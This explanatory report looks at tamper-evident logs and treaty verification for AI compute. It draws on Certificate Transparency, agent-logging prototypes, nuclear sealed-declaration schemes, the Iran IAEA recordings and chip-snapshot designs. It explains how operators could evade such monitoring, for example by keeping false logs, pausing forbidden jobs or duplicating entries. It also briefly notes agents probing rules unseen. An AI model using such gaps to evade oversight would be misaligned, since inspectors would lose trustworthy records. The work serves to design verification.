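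Comparing copies in this way, which engineers call gossip, has proved difficult on the web. Browsers that exchange what they have received can reveal which sites their users visit. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) reported that gossip had seen "next to no deployment in the wild".

A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed for a log. When the keeper presents a new root, the witness checks a consistency proof between the two and signs the new root only if the proof holds. Readers ignore any root that too few witnesses have signed. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) added such signatures to Google's log server, so that roots were checked before readers relied on them rather than afterwards. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) presented a protocol that requires less uptime, storage and contact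 between witnesses, and proved that it prevents split views.

The number of witnesses a cheat must corrupt follows from simple counting. Suppose there are *M* witnesses and readers require signatures from *N* of them, the kind of rule that the specification *tlog cosignature* allows for. Two conflicting roots can both reach *N* signatures only if at least

2*N* − *M*

witnesses sign both, which an honest witness never does. With seven witnesses and a threshold of five, the operator would have to corrupt three. But three hostile witnesses could also block an honest operator by refusing to sign, since only four would be left. A treaty would have to set the threshold with both dangers in mind.

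Filippo Valsorda, a software engineer, describes a newer family of logs that protect against split views better than Certificate Transparency does. In these logs, one party both writes the entries and keeps the log, and readers check inclusion proofs instead of accepting receipts. A compute log has the same structure. The witness network behind such logs is still small. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 dedicated devices placed with custodians around the world, all under a single team's name, and notes that witnesses do not examine what the entries contain.

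### Who should receive the roots

If a treaty sends all roots to one international inspectorate, the operator cannot show different roots to different readers. But the member states then depend on the inspectorate's archive. An official who replaced a stored root as a favor to the operator would remove the protection for every record that root covers. The inspectorate could guard against this by recording the roots it receives in its own transparency log, with the member states as witnesses.

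Sending the roots directly to several states removes this single point of failure. Comparing roots is also much easier than on the web, because the parties are few, they know one another, and the comparison exposes nobody's secrets. If the operator chains its commitments, two states need to compare only the latest one. The states still need a rule for an hour in which some of them received a root and others say they did not. Requiring a minimum number of signed acknowledgments would provide one, with the same trade-off as for witnesses.

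Publishing the roots lets anyone compare them, including states outside the treaty. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare several ways of securing a log's roots, including a signature by the operator, a transparency log, a time-stamping service and a public blockchain. They find that only the blockchain works for parties that have not agreed on an intermediary in advance. They put the cost of one root at about $6.90 on the main Ethereum network and a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. An operator that published a root every hour would pay about $60,000 a year on the main network or $20 on the cheaper one.

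Governments that sign a treaty can agree on an intermediary, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or time-stamping service may then be simpler and cheaper. Publication would also be politically awkward, because it would show everyone when a facility missed its schedule and, for an undeclared military site, reveal that the site exists. For most treaties, it therefore seems better for several governments to hold copies. Occasionally publishing a root would help if outsiders had to be convinced later.

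### A log lost to one flipped bit

At 01:02 UTC on June 30, 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log kept by DigiCert. The monitor had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed their root, which did not match the root DigiCert had signed for that number of entries.

Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitor, traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. He computed the entry's correct hash, then flipped the hash's bits one at a time until the result matched the tree (Ayer 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*). He posted both hashes to the mailing list for log policy. The correct one begins with the byte `b7` and the one in the tree with `b6`, a difference of one bit out of 256. He thought the most likely cause was a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray.

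DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have had to find an entry that produced the wrong hash, which would mean breaking SHA-256. It also could not sign a corrected root for the same number of entries, because that would have looked like a split view. The log became read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Web users noticed nothing, because certificates carry receipts from more than one log.

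The fault is very unlikely to have hidden a different certificate, because a cheat would have needed to find two entries whose hashes differed in a single bit, which takes roughly 2^124 attempts. Inspectors could apply the same test to a compute log and accept a record whose hash differs from the logged one by one bit. The test requires the entry itself, which Ayer had, so inspectors could not use it if the operator had lost the record.

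Yeti 2022 was not unusual. In a later count, Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, lists 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 ended the log:

| Failure | Cases | Ended the log |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper issued a receipt but never added the entry | 6 | 6 |
| Keeper added entries after the promised delay | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Conflicting tree heads | 4 | 4 |
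| Lost data, inconsistent entry or stolen key | 3 | 3 |

The four cases of conflicting tree heads were accidental split views. One operator reused a live log's key for a test log, another mishandled a database recovery, and a third connected a test log to a live log's storage, which ruined two logs.

Overload caused losses too. DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log began reporting database errors on March 27, 2025. A few days later, Blevins (2025) told the mailing list in *DigiCert working to address log issues* that entries appeared to be missing and that the log should be retired. In July, Chrome announced the retirement of another DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, after errors that Ibarra Lopez (2025) described as unrecoverable in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*.

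Ayer concludes from such cases that a keeper should not issue a receipt until it has signed and stored a tree head that includes the entry. He estimates that this rule, simpler storage, and software that tolerates configuration mistakes would together have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A compute log could adopt all three from the start. It would also need spare copies, since the web can withstand the failure of one log only because it has others.

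### Certificates that lay unread for eighteen months

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses the address 1.1.1.1 for a service that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and entered the address by mistake.

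All twelve certificates went into public logs, where anyone could find them. Nobody raised a public alarm until a post appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for security flaws, but its staff misfiled both. On September 3, Youfu Zhang (2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list in *Incident Report* and noted that three were still valid. Cloudflare's engineers saw a message on another list that day, and Fina had revoked every certificate within 20 hours.

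Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the certificates earlier, because it runs its own logs and a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates. It admits that its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, that it had not built good enough filters for the many legitimate certificates in its name, and that it had switched off alerts for some of its own domains because of the resulting noise. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that use such DNS services do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina's would have worked unlogged. It found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

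Within two days, participants in the mailing-list discussion had also found a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to the software company Oracle, and others for private network addresses and malformed names.

The logs had preserved the evidence, but nobody noticed the problem until someone read the entries. An inspectorate that collected hourly roots for years but rarely issued a challenge would be worse off than Cloudflare, because nobody else could read the entries. A treaty would therefore need to set the number of challenges, pay for staff to evaluate them, and provide software that checks every opened record for known warning signs, including unusual kinds of entry that nobody expected to matter.

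### Prototypes that log AI systems

Public logs record one kind of document in a format that changes slowly, while AI systems produce many kinds of event at high speed. Five prototypes from 2026, none of them built to check a treaty, test whether tamper-evident logging can keep up with these events. They record the actions of AI agents (models that use software tools on a person's behalf) or the requests that a model service handles.

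Zhang logs agents' actions on a personal computer. Bindschaedler and colleagues log each tool use in eight parts, including the action the model proposed, the rule that allowed it, any human approval, the command that ran and its effect. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, records the decisions of a filter that allows or refuses requests to a model. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, log every item that leaves a service that processes users' data inside protected hardware, with the recipient and the reason. Seyedkazemi Ardebili packages whole agent runs for later replay.

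| Prototype | An entry counts when | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | the database and the hash tree contain it | 0.7–1.3 ms per action; about 400 actions a second |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | the local hash chain contains it; outsiders can rely on it once its root is on a blockchain | 0.05 ms and 512 bytes per event |
| Beshane | the disk confirms the write, in the strict settings | 16 ms and about 242 requests a second; 0.14 ms and 27,193 a second without waiting for the disk |
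| Shiina and colleagues | enough of the ledger's three servers have committed it | 43 ms per entry; about 880 entries a second at most |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | the run has a signature, a time-stamp and a place in an append-only log | at most 61.6 requests a second in a test with 314 machines |

Beshane's figures vary because any logging system must write each record to disk either before or after it answers the request. Writing first makes each request take about a hundred times as long, but if the system answers first, a crash before the write loses the record. Beshane's software signs a receipt showing which order it used. Beshane rebuilt the system because an earlier paper on the same project had reported speeds that its published code did not reproduce.

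Logging delays matter less when the work takes longer. Shiina and colleagues ran an agent through 723 tasks, such as operating simulated shopping and music accounts. With logging, the average task took 154.34 seconds instead of 153.66, an increase of 0.44%. A delay of 16 or even 43 milliseconds at the start of a training job that runs for days would be negligible.

The rate of entries could be a tighter limit. If each of 100,000 chips wrote one entry a minute, the log would receive about 1,670 entries a second, more than most of these prototypes could handle. At one entry per chip per hour, the rate falls to 28 a second, which all five could handle. An operator that wanted the higher rate could write entries in batches or keep a separate log for each hall. Shiina and colleagues suggest dividing the log among customers in a similar way. Some of the limits come from unfinished software. Zhang's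 prototype reloads every hash in the log whenever it adds an entry, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical.

Saving an entry to the operator's disk protects it from a power cut but doesn't create an outside record of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the difference an outside record makes by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits, missing the edit to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. It exposed none of the ten forks, in which they continued the log in two different ways. Once the roots were on a blockchain, checking the log against them exposed every edit and fork. With a root for every 100 events and one event a second, an attacker who took over the machine could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log.

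### What the prototypes leave out

All five papers acknowledge limits, most of which concern whether the records are true and complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal, so an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace. Zhang's software stores whatever result the agent reports for a command without checking it. It also does not record attempts that it blocks, so an inspector would not see an agent testing the rules. Beshane does not prove that any model ran or prevent the holder of the signing key from keeping two histories.

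Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured the system's completeness in ten test scenarios. It captured every expected model call and every expected tool call through a standard interface. But it captured only 65% of all the kinds of evidence the scenarios should have produced, because it does not yet record some categories of event. Tests with a known list of events would be just as useful for a compute log, since an operator can run them before any treaty depends on the result.

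Shiina and colleagues come closest to a complete log. Their software releases data only after the ledger has confirmed the entry, and when they compared the log with 13,402 requests received outside the system, each request had one matching entry. They also tie each copy of the service to a single ledger key, which users check before sending anything, so the provider cannot log to one ledger and show users another. These guarantees depend on protected hardware and its signed statements about the software it runs. They do not cover availability. If too many of the ledger's servers fail at once, users can no longer retrieve their records and may be unable to tell whether the failure was an accident or an attempt to conceal them.

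### Keepers with little reason to cheat

Certificate Transparency shows that ordinary companies can run append-only logs with tens of millions of entries, and that outsiders can catch a one-bit error in them. It provides much less evidence about operators who want to deceive. Ayer attributes the log failures with known causes to software design, storage, configuration, staffing, cosmic rays and one security breach. Four failures remain unexplained, and he suspects a design fault in those too. The operators were mostly businesses that lost reputation when a log failed and gained nothing from a false entry, and few, if any, were states with secrets to protect.

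Browser makers could also easily discipline a log that failed. They retired it, and certificate authorities moved to another one. An inspectorate that loses confidence in a country's compute log cannot switch to a different country. It has to accept the gap in the record, investigate it or accuse the government, which may blame a deliberate gap on an overloaded database.

The prototypes also assume limited adversaries. Shiina and colleagues assume a provider that will not cheat in ways users could notice, much like the covert adversary in Shavit's design. Beshane excludes an attacker who can replace the code, the keys, the logs and the verifier's settings together. A state that runs its own data center controls the code, keys and logs from the day the center opens.

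## Arms-control precedents: sealed declarations and recordings held by the inspected state

Nuclear inspectors have always dealt with states that control their own records. Since 1990, researchers have proposed schemes in which a state seals a secret declaration with a commitment and opens it later, piece by piece. No known arms-control treaty has used such a scheme. The closest real case is Iran, which from 2021 held recordings from the cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

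### Early proposals for sealed declarations

In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that NATO and the Soviet Union use cryptographic commitments to declare their conventional forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025). In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed something similar for nuclear stockpiles. Each side would hash a full declaration of its weapons, hand over the hash, and reveal the contents gradually as confidence grew.

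An earlier Academy study, from 1997, shows why states might want this. It called for nuclear powers to disclose the location, type and status of every nuclear explosive device, and the history of every device they had ever made. Such a declaration would help inspectors a great deal, but it would also give an enemy a list of targets.

Glaser and Philippe (2017) describe two uses for sealed declarations in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. A state could commit to its inventory long before any treaty existed and later open the old records to show where a particular warhead came from. Inspectors could also count warheads without tagging them. The state would open the entries for one site, and the inspectors would compare them with what they found there.

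The first use carries over directly to AI. An operator could start lodging commitments to its compute logs before governments reach any agreement. If an agreement followed five years later, the operator could open records from those years that it could not have rewritten since.

### A sealed map of North Korea

Philippe and colleagues worked out the most complete scheme of this kind, for talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a full declaration of nuclear and missile sites at the start. North Korea had reason to fear that the Americans would keep the list and use it if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea's diplomats could instead bring a single hash on a piece of paper.

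The hash is the root of a Merkle tree built on a map. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the country, from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. This gives

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points,

each standing for roughly one square mile. Every point has its own leaf in the tree, and its coordinates, written as 18 binary digits, are the path from the root to that leaf. An inclusion proof for one point takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, and reveals nothing about any other point.

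Philippe and colleagues expected North Korea to have 100 to 200 sites to declare. Each of the other 151,000 or so leaves would contain a commitment to the statement that nothing is at that location. The state can therefore prove that it declared no site at a location by opening that one leaf, whereas with an ordinary sealed list it would have to open the whole list.

The entry for a real site has layers:

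- The outer message contains a random number from North Korea, a freshness number from the inspectors, the type of facility, its coordinates and its status. It also contains the hash of an inner message.
- The inner message lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site, along with the isotopes in the material.

North Korea could open the outer message during one round of talks and the inner one shortly before an inspection. The inner message needs its own random number, or the inspectors could guess a small warhead count from its hash.

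In the first stage, North Korea would freeze production and promise not to move weapons between sites, while satellites monitored the sites for movement. Inspectors would then visit the sites one at a time. The United States would learn more if it could choose them at random, but North Korea might prefer to begin with sites the Americans already knew about. The scheme allows either approach, and each visit that confirms an entry makes the unopened entries more credible.

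#### Challenging an empty leaf

Suppose American intelligence suspects a weapons store in a valley that North Korea has not mentioned. The United States names the coordinates, and North Korea opens the outer message of the corresponding leaf. If North Korea declared a site there, both sides can wait for a scheduled inspection. If it declared that nothing is there, inspectors make a special visit. Finding warheads would prove that declaration false, and North Korea could not claim to have declared the site all along.

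North Korea could try to protect hidden sites by declaring hundreds of imaginary ones, so that a challenge would usually lead only to a later inspection. But inspectors would eventually visit some of the declared locations and find empty fields.

The test depends on inspectors already having a suspicion about where to look. If one hidden store lay among 151,000 supposedly empty points, 100 random special inspections would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. The sealed map does not replace intelligence from satellites and informants, but it makes that intelligence more useful, because a state hiding a store has to contradict it in a form that inspectors can check.

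For a declaration that changes over time, North Korea would submit a new signed commitment each period, chained to the previous one as in a compute log.

### Passports for warheads

Perry and Zhukov move from a map of sites to a running record for each warhead, which they call a passport. Whenever the United States or Russia moved, repaired or dismantled a warhead, it would add an entry recording the time, place, operation, personnel and replaceable parts. The entry would also contain the hash of the warhead's previous entry. The state would immediately send the other side a commitment to each new entry.

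The commitments do not show which warhead they concern or how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, each side picks some of the commitments it holds and asks to see certain fields. If Russia learns from one entry that a warhead was under maintenance in Texas, it can also ask for the hash of the previous entry. That hash identifies an earlier commitment about the same warhead, and Russia can use the treaty's rules to work out part of what the earlier entry must say. For example, a warhead cannot change location without a transport entry.

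Each commitment comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a short mathematical proof that shows the hidden entry obeys the agreed rules and reveals nothing else about it. The rules cover, for example, how long a journey may take and which facilities may dismantle a warhead. If a blizzard delays a Russian train by a day, breaking the rule on transport times, Russia cannot produce the usual proof. Russia instead marks the entry as an exception and reveals its explanation, which the United States can accept or refer to a joint commission.

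Perry and Zhukov built a prototype with invented data after consulting retired Pentagon staff who had worked with the two countries' inventory systems. Their team showed a version to the US State Department in 2023. On a rented cloud server, one proof took about 37 minutes to prepare and 23 milliseconds to check. The receiving side would have to store about 22 GB for 10,000 updates a day over 30 years.

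To produce these proofs for a log with hourly entries for each of 100,000 chips, an operator would need about 62,000 such servers working in parallel. Much of the computation comes from combining SHA-256 with a Russian standard. Hash functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs can require less than a hundredth of the computation, although cryptographers have had less time to attack them. An operator could also limit the proofs to hourly totals, for instance by proving that no more chips were at work than the building contains.

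Such a proof shows only that a record is consistent with the rules, so a carefully invented record would also pass. Perry and Zhukov accept that the system needs accurate data to start with. They argue that both governments have strong reasons to keep accurate warhead inventories, because a state that maintained a second, false database might lose track of a bomb, and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies.

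This argument is weaker for AI. An operator also needs accurate internal records to schedule jobs and bill customers, but it can keep a false copy for inspectors without much trouble. If its staff confuse the two versions, the worst outcome is probably a wrong invoice or a failed job.

### Empty silos without a treaty

In *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Patton and Podvig ask what a state can prove when it has no treaty partner. In their main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to load no more than 100 of them.

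1. The state publishes the locations of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret numbered list of 200 empty silos, adds a random number to each entry, and publishes the 200 hashes.
3. Every six months, on the day before a date fixed in advance, a public source of random numbers selects two entries. It could be a European lottery or a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake readings and Santiago's public transport.
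4. The state opens both entries, and anyone can check them against the published hashes.
5. The random number also selects one of the two silos. The state opens its lid the next day so that commercial satellites can photograph the inside.

Suppose the state secretly loads 150 silos. That leaves only 150 empty, but its list needs 200 entries. If it fills the gap with 50 loaded silos, each demonstration has a 25% chance of selecting one of them. After five years and ten demonstrations, the chance of exposure is about 94%.

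The state could cheat more safely by listing 50 of its empty silos twice. The random numbers make the two copies look different, and every demonstration would show a silo that really is empty. Patton and Podvig draw two entries at a time to guard against this, but they concede that the chance of finding duplicates is small. In this example it would be 1 in 400 per draw. The chance improves as opened entries accumulate, but the state may publish a new list whenever it wants, and the earlier openings would then no longer help to find duplicates.

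The grid of Philippe and colleagues avoids this weakness because each place has exactly one leaf. A state could likewise give each of its 300 silos one leaf marked "loaded" or "empty", although random draws would sometimes reveal a loaded silo. A compute log needs similar protection, because an operator could otherwise enter one lawful job under two numbers and use the second entry to account for the chips that ran a secret job.

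One day's notice might be long enough to remove a missile, although Patton and Podvig hold that it is too short. They estimate that it takes at least several hours to remove the warheads and several more to remove the missile. They also acknowledge that a demonstration proves compliance only at that moment, but they argue that a state that wanted 150 loaded silos between demonstrations would have to carry out 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which other countries would probably notice.

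An AI operator, by contrast, can stop a forbidden job within seconds of hearing that inspectors are coming and restart it from saved weights when they leave.

### No use in a treaty so far

These schemes remain proposals and prototypes. In 2019, Philippe and colleagues hoped that North Korea would become the first precedent for such methods. According to Perry and Zhukov, past nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites, intelligence, notifications and on-site inspections. Patton and Podvig planned a field experiment for their silo scheme, but no government has yet committed to using the scheme.

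There is no record of how a government behaves when an inspectorate holds commitments to its secrets and asks it to open one, but there is a well-documented case in which the inspected government kept the actual records.

### The recordings in Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran let the IAEA monitor activities that its ordinary safeguards agreement did not cover, including the manufacture of parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended this additional monitoring on February 23, 2021. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes a stopgap of up to three months that Iran and the agency had agreed on two days earlier. The agency's cameras and meters would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings under seal, and the agency would see them only if Iran returned to the deal.

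The aim was to preserve what inspectors call *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken account of what exists and what has happened to it. Iran then used the recordings as leverage. Within days, its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on state television that Iran would delete them if sanctions were still in place after three months, according to IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021).

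Iran did not carry out the threat. In May it agreed to another month, then wrote that it had decided not to extend the arrangement but would not erase the data for now. When the month ended, the IAEA reported that Iran had not answered its letter about what would happen next. According to the IAEA's report of September 7, 2021, the agency had only informal indications for much of that summer that its equipment was still recording. Equipment that does not regularly send data to Vienna also needs servicing every three months, and the IAEA did not get access by the August deadline.

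#### The missing memory at Karaj

On June 23, 2021, an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, hit a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran removed the agency's four cameras and let inspectors see them on September 4. One was destroyed, another was badly damaged, and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras, but the destroyed camera's memory and recording unit were missing.

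That month Iran agreed to let the agency service its equipment and to keep the storage media under both sides' seals. The IAEA's update of September 26, 2021, reports that inspectors replaced the media at every location except Karaj, where Iran turned them away. The agency did not install new cameras there until December, and it could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

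The two sides never settled what had happened to the missing memory. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, doubted that the footage was simply gone. An Iranian official replied that the attack had destroyed the memory, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021).

#### The end of the recordings

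In June 2022, Iran told the IAEA that all 27 cameras installed under the deal had to be removed, along with the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. The agency reported on June 9 that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the stored data stayed under seal and the equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks. The equipment was not reinstalled in time.

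In September 2022, the IAEA warned that it would face considerable challenges in confirming Iran's declared inventory even if Iran supplied every record and the recordings proved complete and accurate. In November, the agency said it would have to establish the integrity, comprehensiveness and accuracy of the recordings from February 21, 2021, to June 8, 2022, which were still in Iran.

The IAEA reported on September 3, 2025, that it no longer knows how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made, or how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate it has produced and holds, and that it cannot restore this knowledge. In 2022, inspectors put recordings into storage at the Tehran Research Center and at two workshops in Isfahan. In June 2025, Israeli and American attacks hit a building at the Tehran center and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. It is unclear whether the recordings were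 still in storage there or survived.

By November 2026, inspectors had not returned to any of the facilities bombed in that campaign, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran said talks on monitoring could not go ahead while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A state that has been bombed will probably worry about target lists at least as much as North Korea did in 2019.

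### What hourly hashes would have changed

If each camera in Iran had also sent a hash of its footage to Vienna every hour, the agency would have known throughout the summer of 2021 that its equipment was running. At Karaj, it would have known when each camera stopped, and it could have checked the three recovered camera memories against their hashes without relying on seals.

Hashes would have let the agency verify the recordings' integrity, one of the three properties it wanted to establish, and identify which hours were missing. Accuracy would still have depended on where the cameras pointed and whether anyone had interfered with the view. Hashes could not have recovered the lost footage or compelled Iran to hand over the rest.

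Compute logs are easier to protect against loss because they are small. An operator could deposit an encrypted copy abroad with each commitment and keep only the key. If it kept copies of the key in several places, it could not blame a fire or an air strike for a missing log. It could still refuse to hand over the key, but it would have to do so openly. The data needed to re-run a training job is much bulkier, so an operator might plausibly keep it in one place and lose it there.

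The Iranian recordings were also easier to trust from the start than most compute logs would be. The IAEA owned and installed the cameras and sealed the storage media, whereas a data-center operator's own scheduler writes its log.

### Objects that remain and events that are over

The sealed map and the silo scheme both end with someone checking the sealed declaration against a physical object, and how well this check works depends on what can still be observed.

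| What the state declares | How quickly it can remove the evidence | What inspectors can find later |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | Hours, with heavy equipment that satellites may see | The missile, or an empty silo |
| Warhead in a store | As long as it takes to move it, possibly in view of satellites | The warhead, if they know where to look |
| Centrifuge parts made in a given month | As long as it takes to hide small parts | Some of the parts, but no proof of how many others exist |
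| Training run on a given day | Seconds, when the next job overwrites the chips' memory | Saved records, and the model's weights if they find a copy |

Centrifuge parts are the closest nuclear equivalent to a training run. After 2021, the IAEA could still inspect Iran's enrichment halls and count the installed centrifuges, but it could not work out from that count how many rotors Iran had made during the months without surveillance. That uncertainty is permanent, even though every rotor was a physical object that must have ended up somewhere.

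A finished training run leaves even less behind. Its main product is a file of weights, which the operator can copy, encrypt and carry out of the building on a few disks. A special inspection of an undeclared data center would find the chips, and that alone might prove a violation, but it would not reveal what the chips had computed.

The nuclear schemes therefore suit records of chips better than records of the jobs run on them. A government could seal a map of its data centers, with the number of chips at each, and inspectors could challenge an empty leaf as they would in North Korea. But inspectors have no physical object to compare with the opened record of a job.

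If the operator has kept the inputs, data-center inspectors can check a recorded calculation by having a computer repeat it. Nuclear inspectors lack this option because nobody can repeat a warhead's journey to check its passport. Without the inputs, the evidence has to come from something that observed the chips or their network cables while the job was running and that the operator could not secretly control.

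## Two designs for AI data centers: hashes made by chips and hashes made on the network

Two published designs are meant to supply that kind of evidence. In Shavit's design, each AI chip hashes part of the model it is training, and the operator cannot predict when. The design by Cankaya and colleagues hashes the traffic on the cables between a data center and the outside world, without changing the chips.

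Both papers are engineering analyses. Shavit offers a high-level design and lists unsolved problems, and Cankaya and colleagues say theirs is conceptual and needs testing. Neither paper reports a trial in a working data center, so the figures for cost and detection come from calculation.

### A copy of the weights at a random moment

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards and load one onto each chip. Every training step updates the shards, which means each chip's memory always holds part of the run's latest result.

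Shavit uses the shard as a fingerprint of the run. Its millions or billions of numbers follow almost entirely from the training data, the settings and the random starting point. An operator that has to explain a shard should therefore find it very hard to invent an innocent run that ends in the same numbers. The actual difficulty depends on tests that re-run parts of the training.

The logging works as follows:

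1. At every clock cycle there is a tiny chance that the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, interrupts the work. In Shavit's example this happens to each chip once every ten days on average.
2. The firmware freezes the chip briefly and copies the shard to the operator's own storage.
3. It hashes the shard, using the chip's own processing power to keep this cheap.
4. It either saves the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspectorate trusts. If it uses the server, the chip stays frozen until the server acknowledges receipt.
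5. Months later, the inspectorate can ask the operator for the shard that matches the hash.

The snapshots have to happen at random times. If they followed a fixed schedule, the operator could load harmless weights just before each one and put the real weights back afterwards.

A hash sent to the server is better protected than one saved on the chip, because it leaves the operator's reach at once. A hash saved on the chip stays in the operator's building until an inspector reads it, so its safety depends on how well the chip resists tampering. Shavit includes this second option for data centers with no outside connection.

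The hashes take up little space. A stock of 100,000 chips would produce about 10,000 a day, or 320 KB before signatures. The copied weights need far more space. If every snapshot filled the 80 GB of memory on an H100, a year of snapshots would take up 292 petabytes (a petabyte, PB, is a million gigabytes). The actual total would be lower because weights share that memory with other data.

The pauses may be a bigger problem. Chips in a training run work in step, so one frozen chip can hold up all the others. A job on 4,096 chips would pause about 410 times a day and lose about 0.5% of its time if each pause lasted one second. A job on 100,000 chips would pause 10,000 times a day and lose nearly 12%. Shavit therefore recommends the lowest snapshot rate that still leaves evidence on most of the chips in a large run. The largest runs could use a lower rate because they leave evidence on more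 chips.

### Explaining each hash

The inspectorate learns nothing from the hash of one shard alone, so for every hash that the chips have logged, the operator must also report hashes of the matching training transcript. This commits the operator to an explanation before it learns which explanations the inspectorate will test.

Small jobs need transcripts too, because an inspector cannot tell from a shard how large a run it came from. Shavit leaves open whether an operator could prove more efficiently that a chip had taken part only in a short run.

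The firmware could also log a hash of the settings and data when a run begins. The operator does not then know what weights will result or when a snapshot will come, so it cannot fit a false plan to them. This does not work well for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data during the run.

Snapshots can help show whether a log line is true, as well as whether it has changed. Suppose the operator recorded job 1182 as using 4,096 chips for 24 hours. At Shavit's rate, a job of that size should produce about 410 snapshots. If the job actually used 8,000 chips, there would be about 390 more, and the operator would have to attribute them to other jobs and produce convincing transcripts for those.

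### How many chips inspectors must examine

Even if the hashes arrive over a network, inspectors must examine some of the chips in person. They check that each chip's serial number matches the one they asked for, which shows that the operator has not secretly sold the chip. They also read the hashes stored on the chip and look for signs of tampering. An operator that does not want inspectors in its data center can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

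Inspectors need to find only one chip that logged a snapshot during a forbidden run. Shavit calculates the number of chips to examine in each inspection period as

*s* = [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*f* *T*ₘ)))] × (*T*ₘ / *T*)

where

- *p* is the desired probability of detection;
- *H* is the size of the run in FLOP;
- *a* is the number of operations one chip performs in a day;
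- *T* is the length of the run in days;
- *C* is the number of chips the operator owns;
- *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day;
- *T*ₘ is the length of the inspection period in days.

Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s spreads a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP over a year. Inspectors come every 30 days and want a 90% chance of catching the run.

1. The run takes about 115,000 chip-days, so it occupies 314 chips for the year, or 0.314% of the stock.
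2. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that has spent 30 days on the run has logged at least one with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.
3. One randomly chosen chip therefore provides evidence with probability 0.314% × 95%, or about 0.298%.
4. The chance that *n* inspections all miss is (1 − 0.00298)^*n*, which falls to 10% when *n* reaches 771.
5. Spread over the year, that makes about 63 inspections every 30 days.

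The share of chips that must be inspected each year hardly changes with the total number of chips. An operator with 1,000 chips would need 7 inspections a year, and one with ten million would need about 77,200. The share depends much more on the size of the training run to be caught. With 100,000 chips, catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP takes 60 inspections a year, but catching one the size of GPT-3's takes 24,300, or nearly a quarter of the chips. The method therefore suits limits on the largest runs.

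The formula also explains the choice of snapshot rate. Ten times as many snapshots would reduce the 771 inspections by only about 5%, because most chips in the run already hold a snapshot. With a tenth as many snapshots, the inspectors would need about 2,830 inspections.

A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run broke the limit, because the operator could have stopped before reaching it. *H* therefore counts only the operations performed after the run passes the limit. If the limit is about 10^25 FLOP, 63 inspections a month catch a run that continues to twice that size. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOP in total, the inspectorate could set the threshold at half that amount. Only the last six months of a year-long run would then count, and the number of inspections would double to about 127 a month.

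### Why spreading out the run does not help

Using fewer chips for longer would lower an operator's chance of detection only slightly. Each inspection would be less likely to find one of the chips, but there would be more inspections. With a tenth of the chips and ten times as many years, the chance of detection in the example would fall only from 90% to 89.96%. Across all the cases Shavit plotted, it fell by less than 5%.

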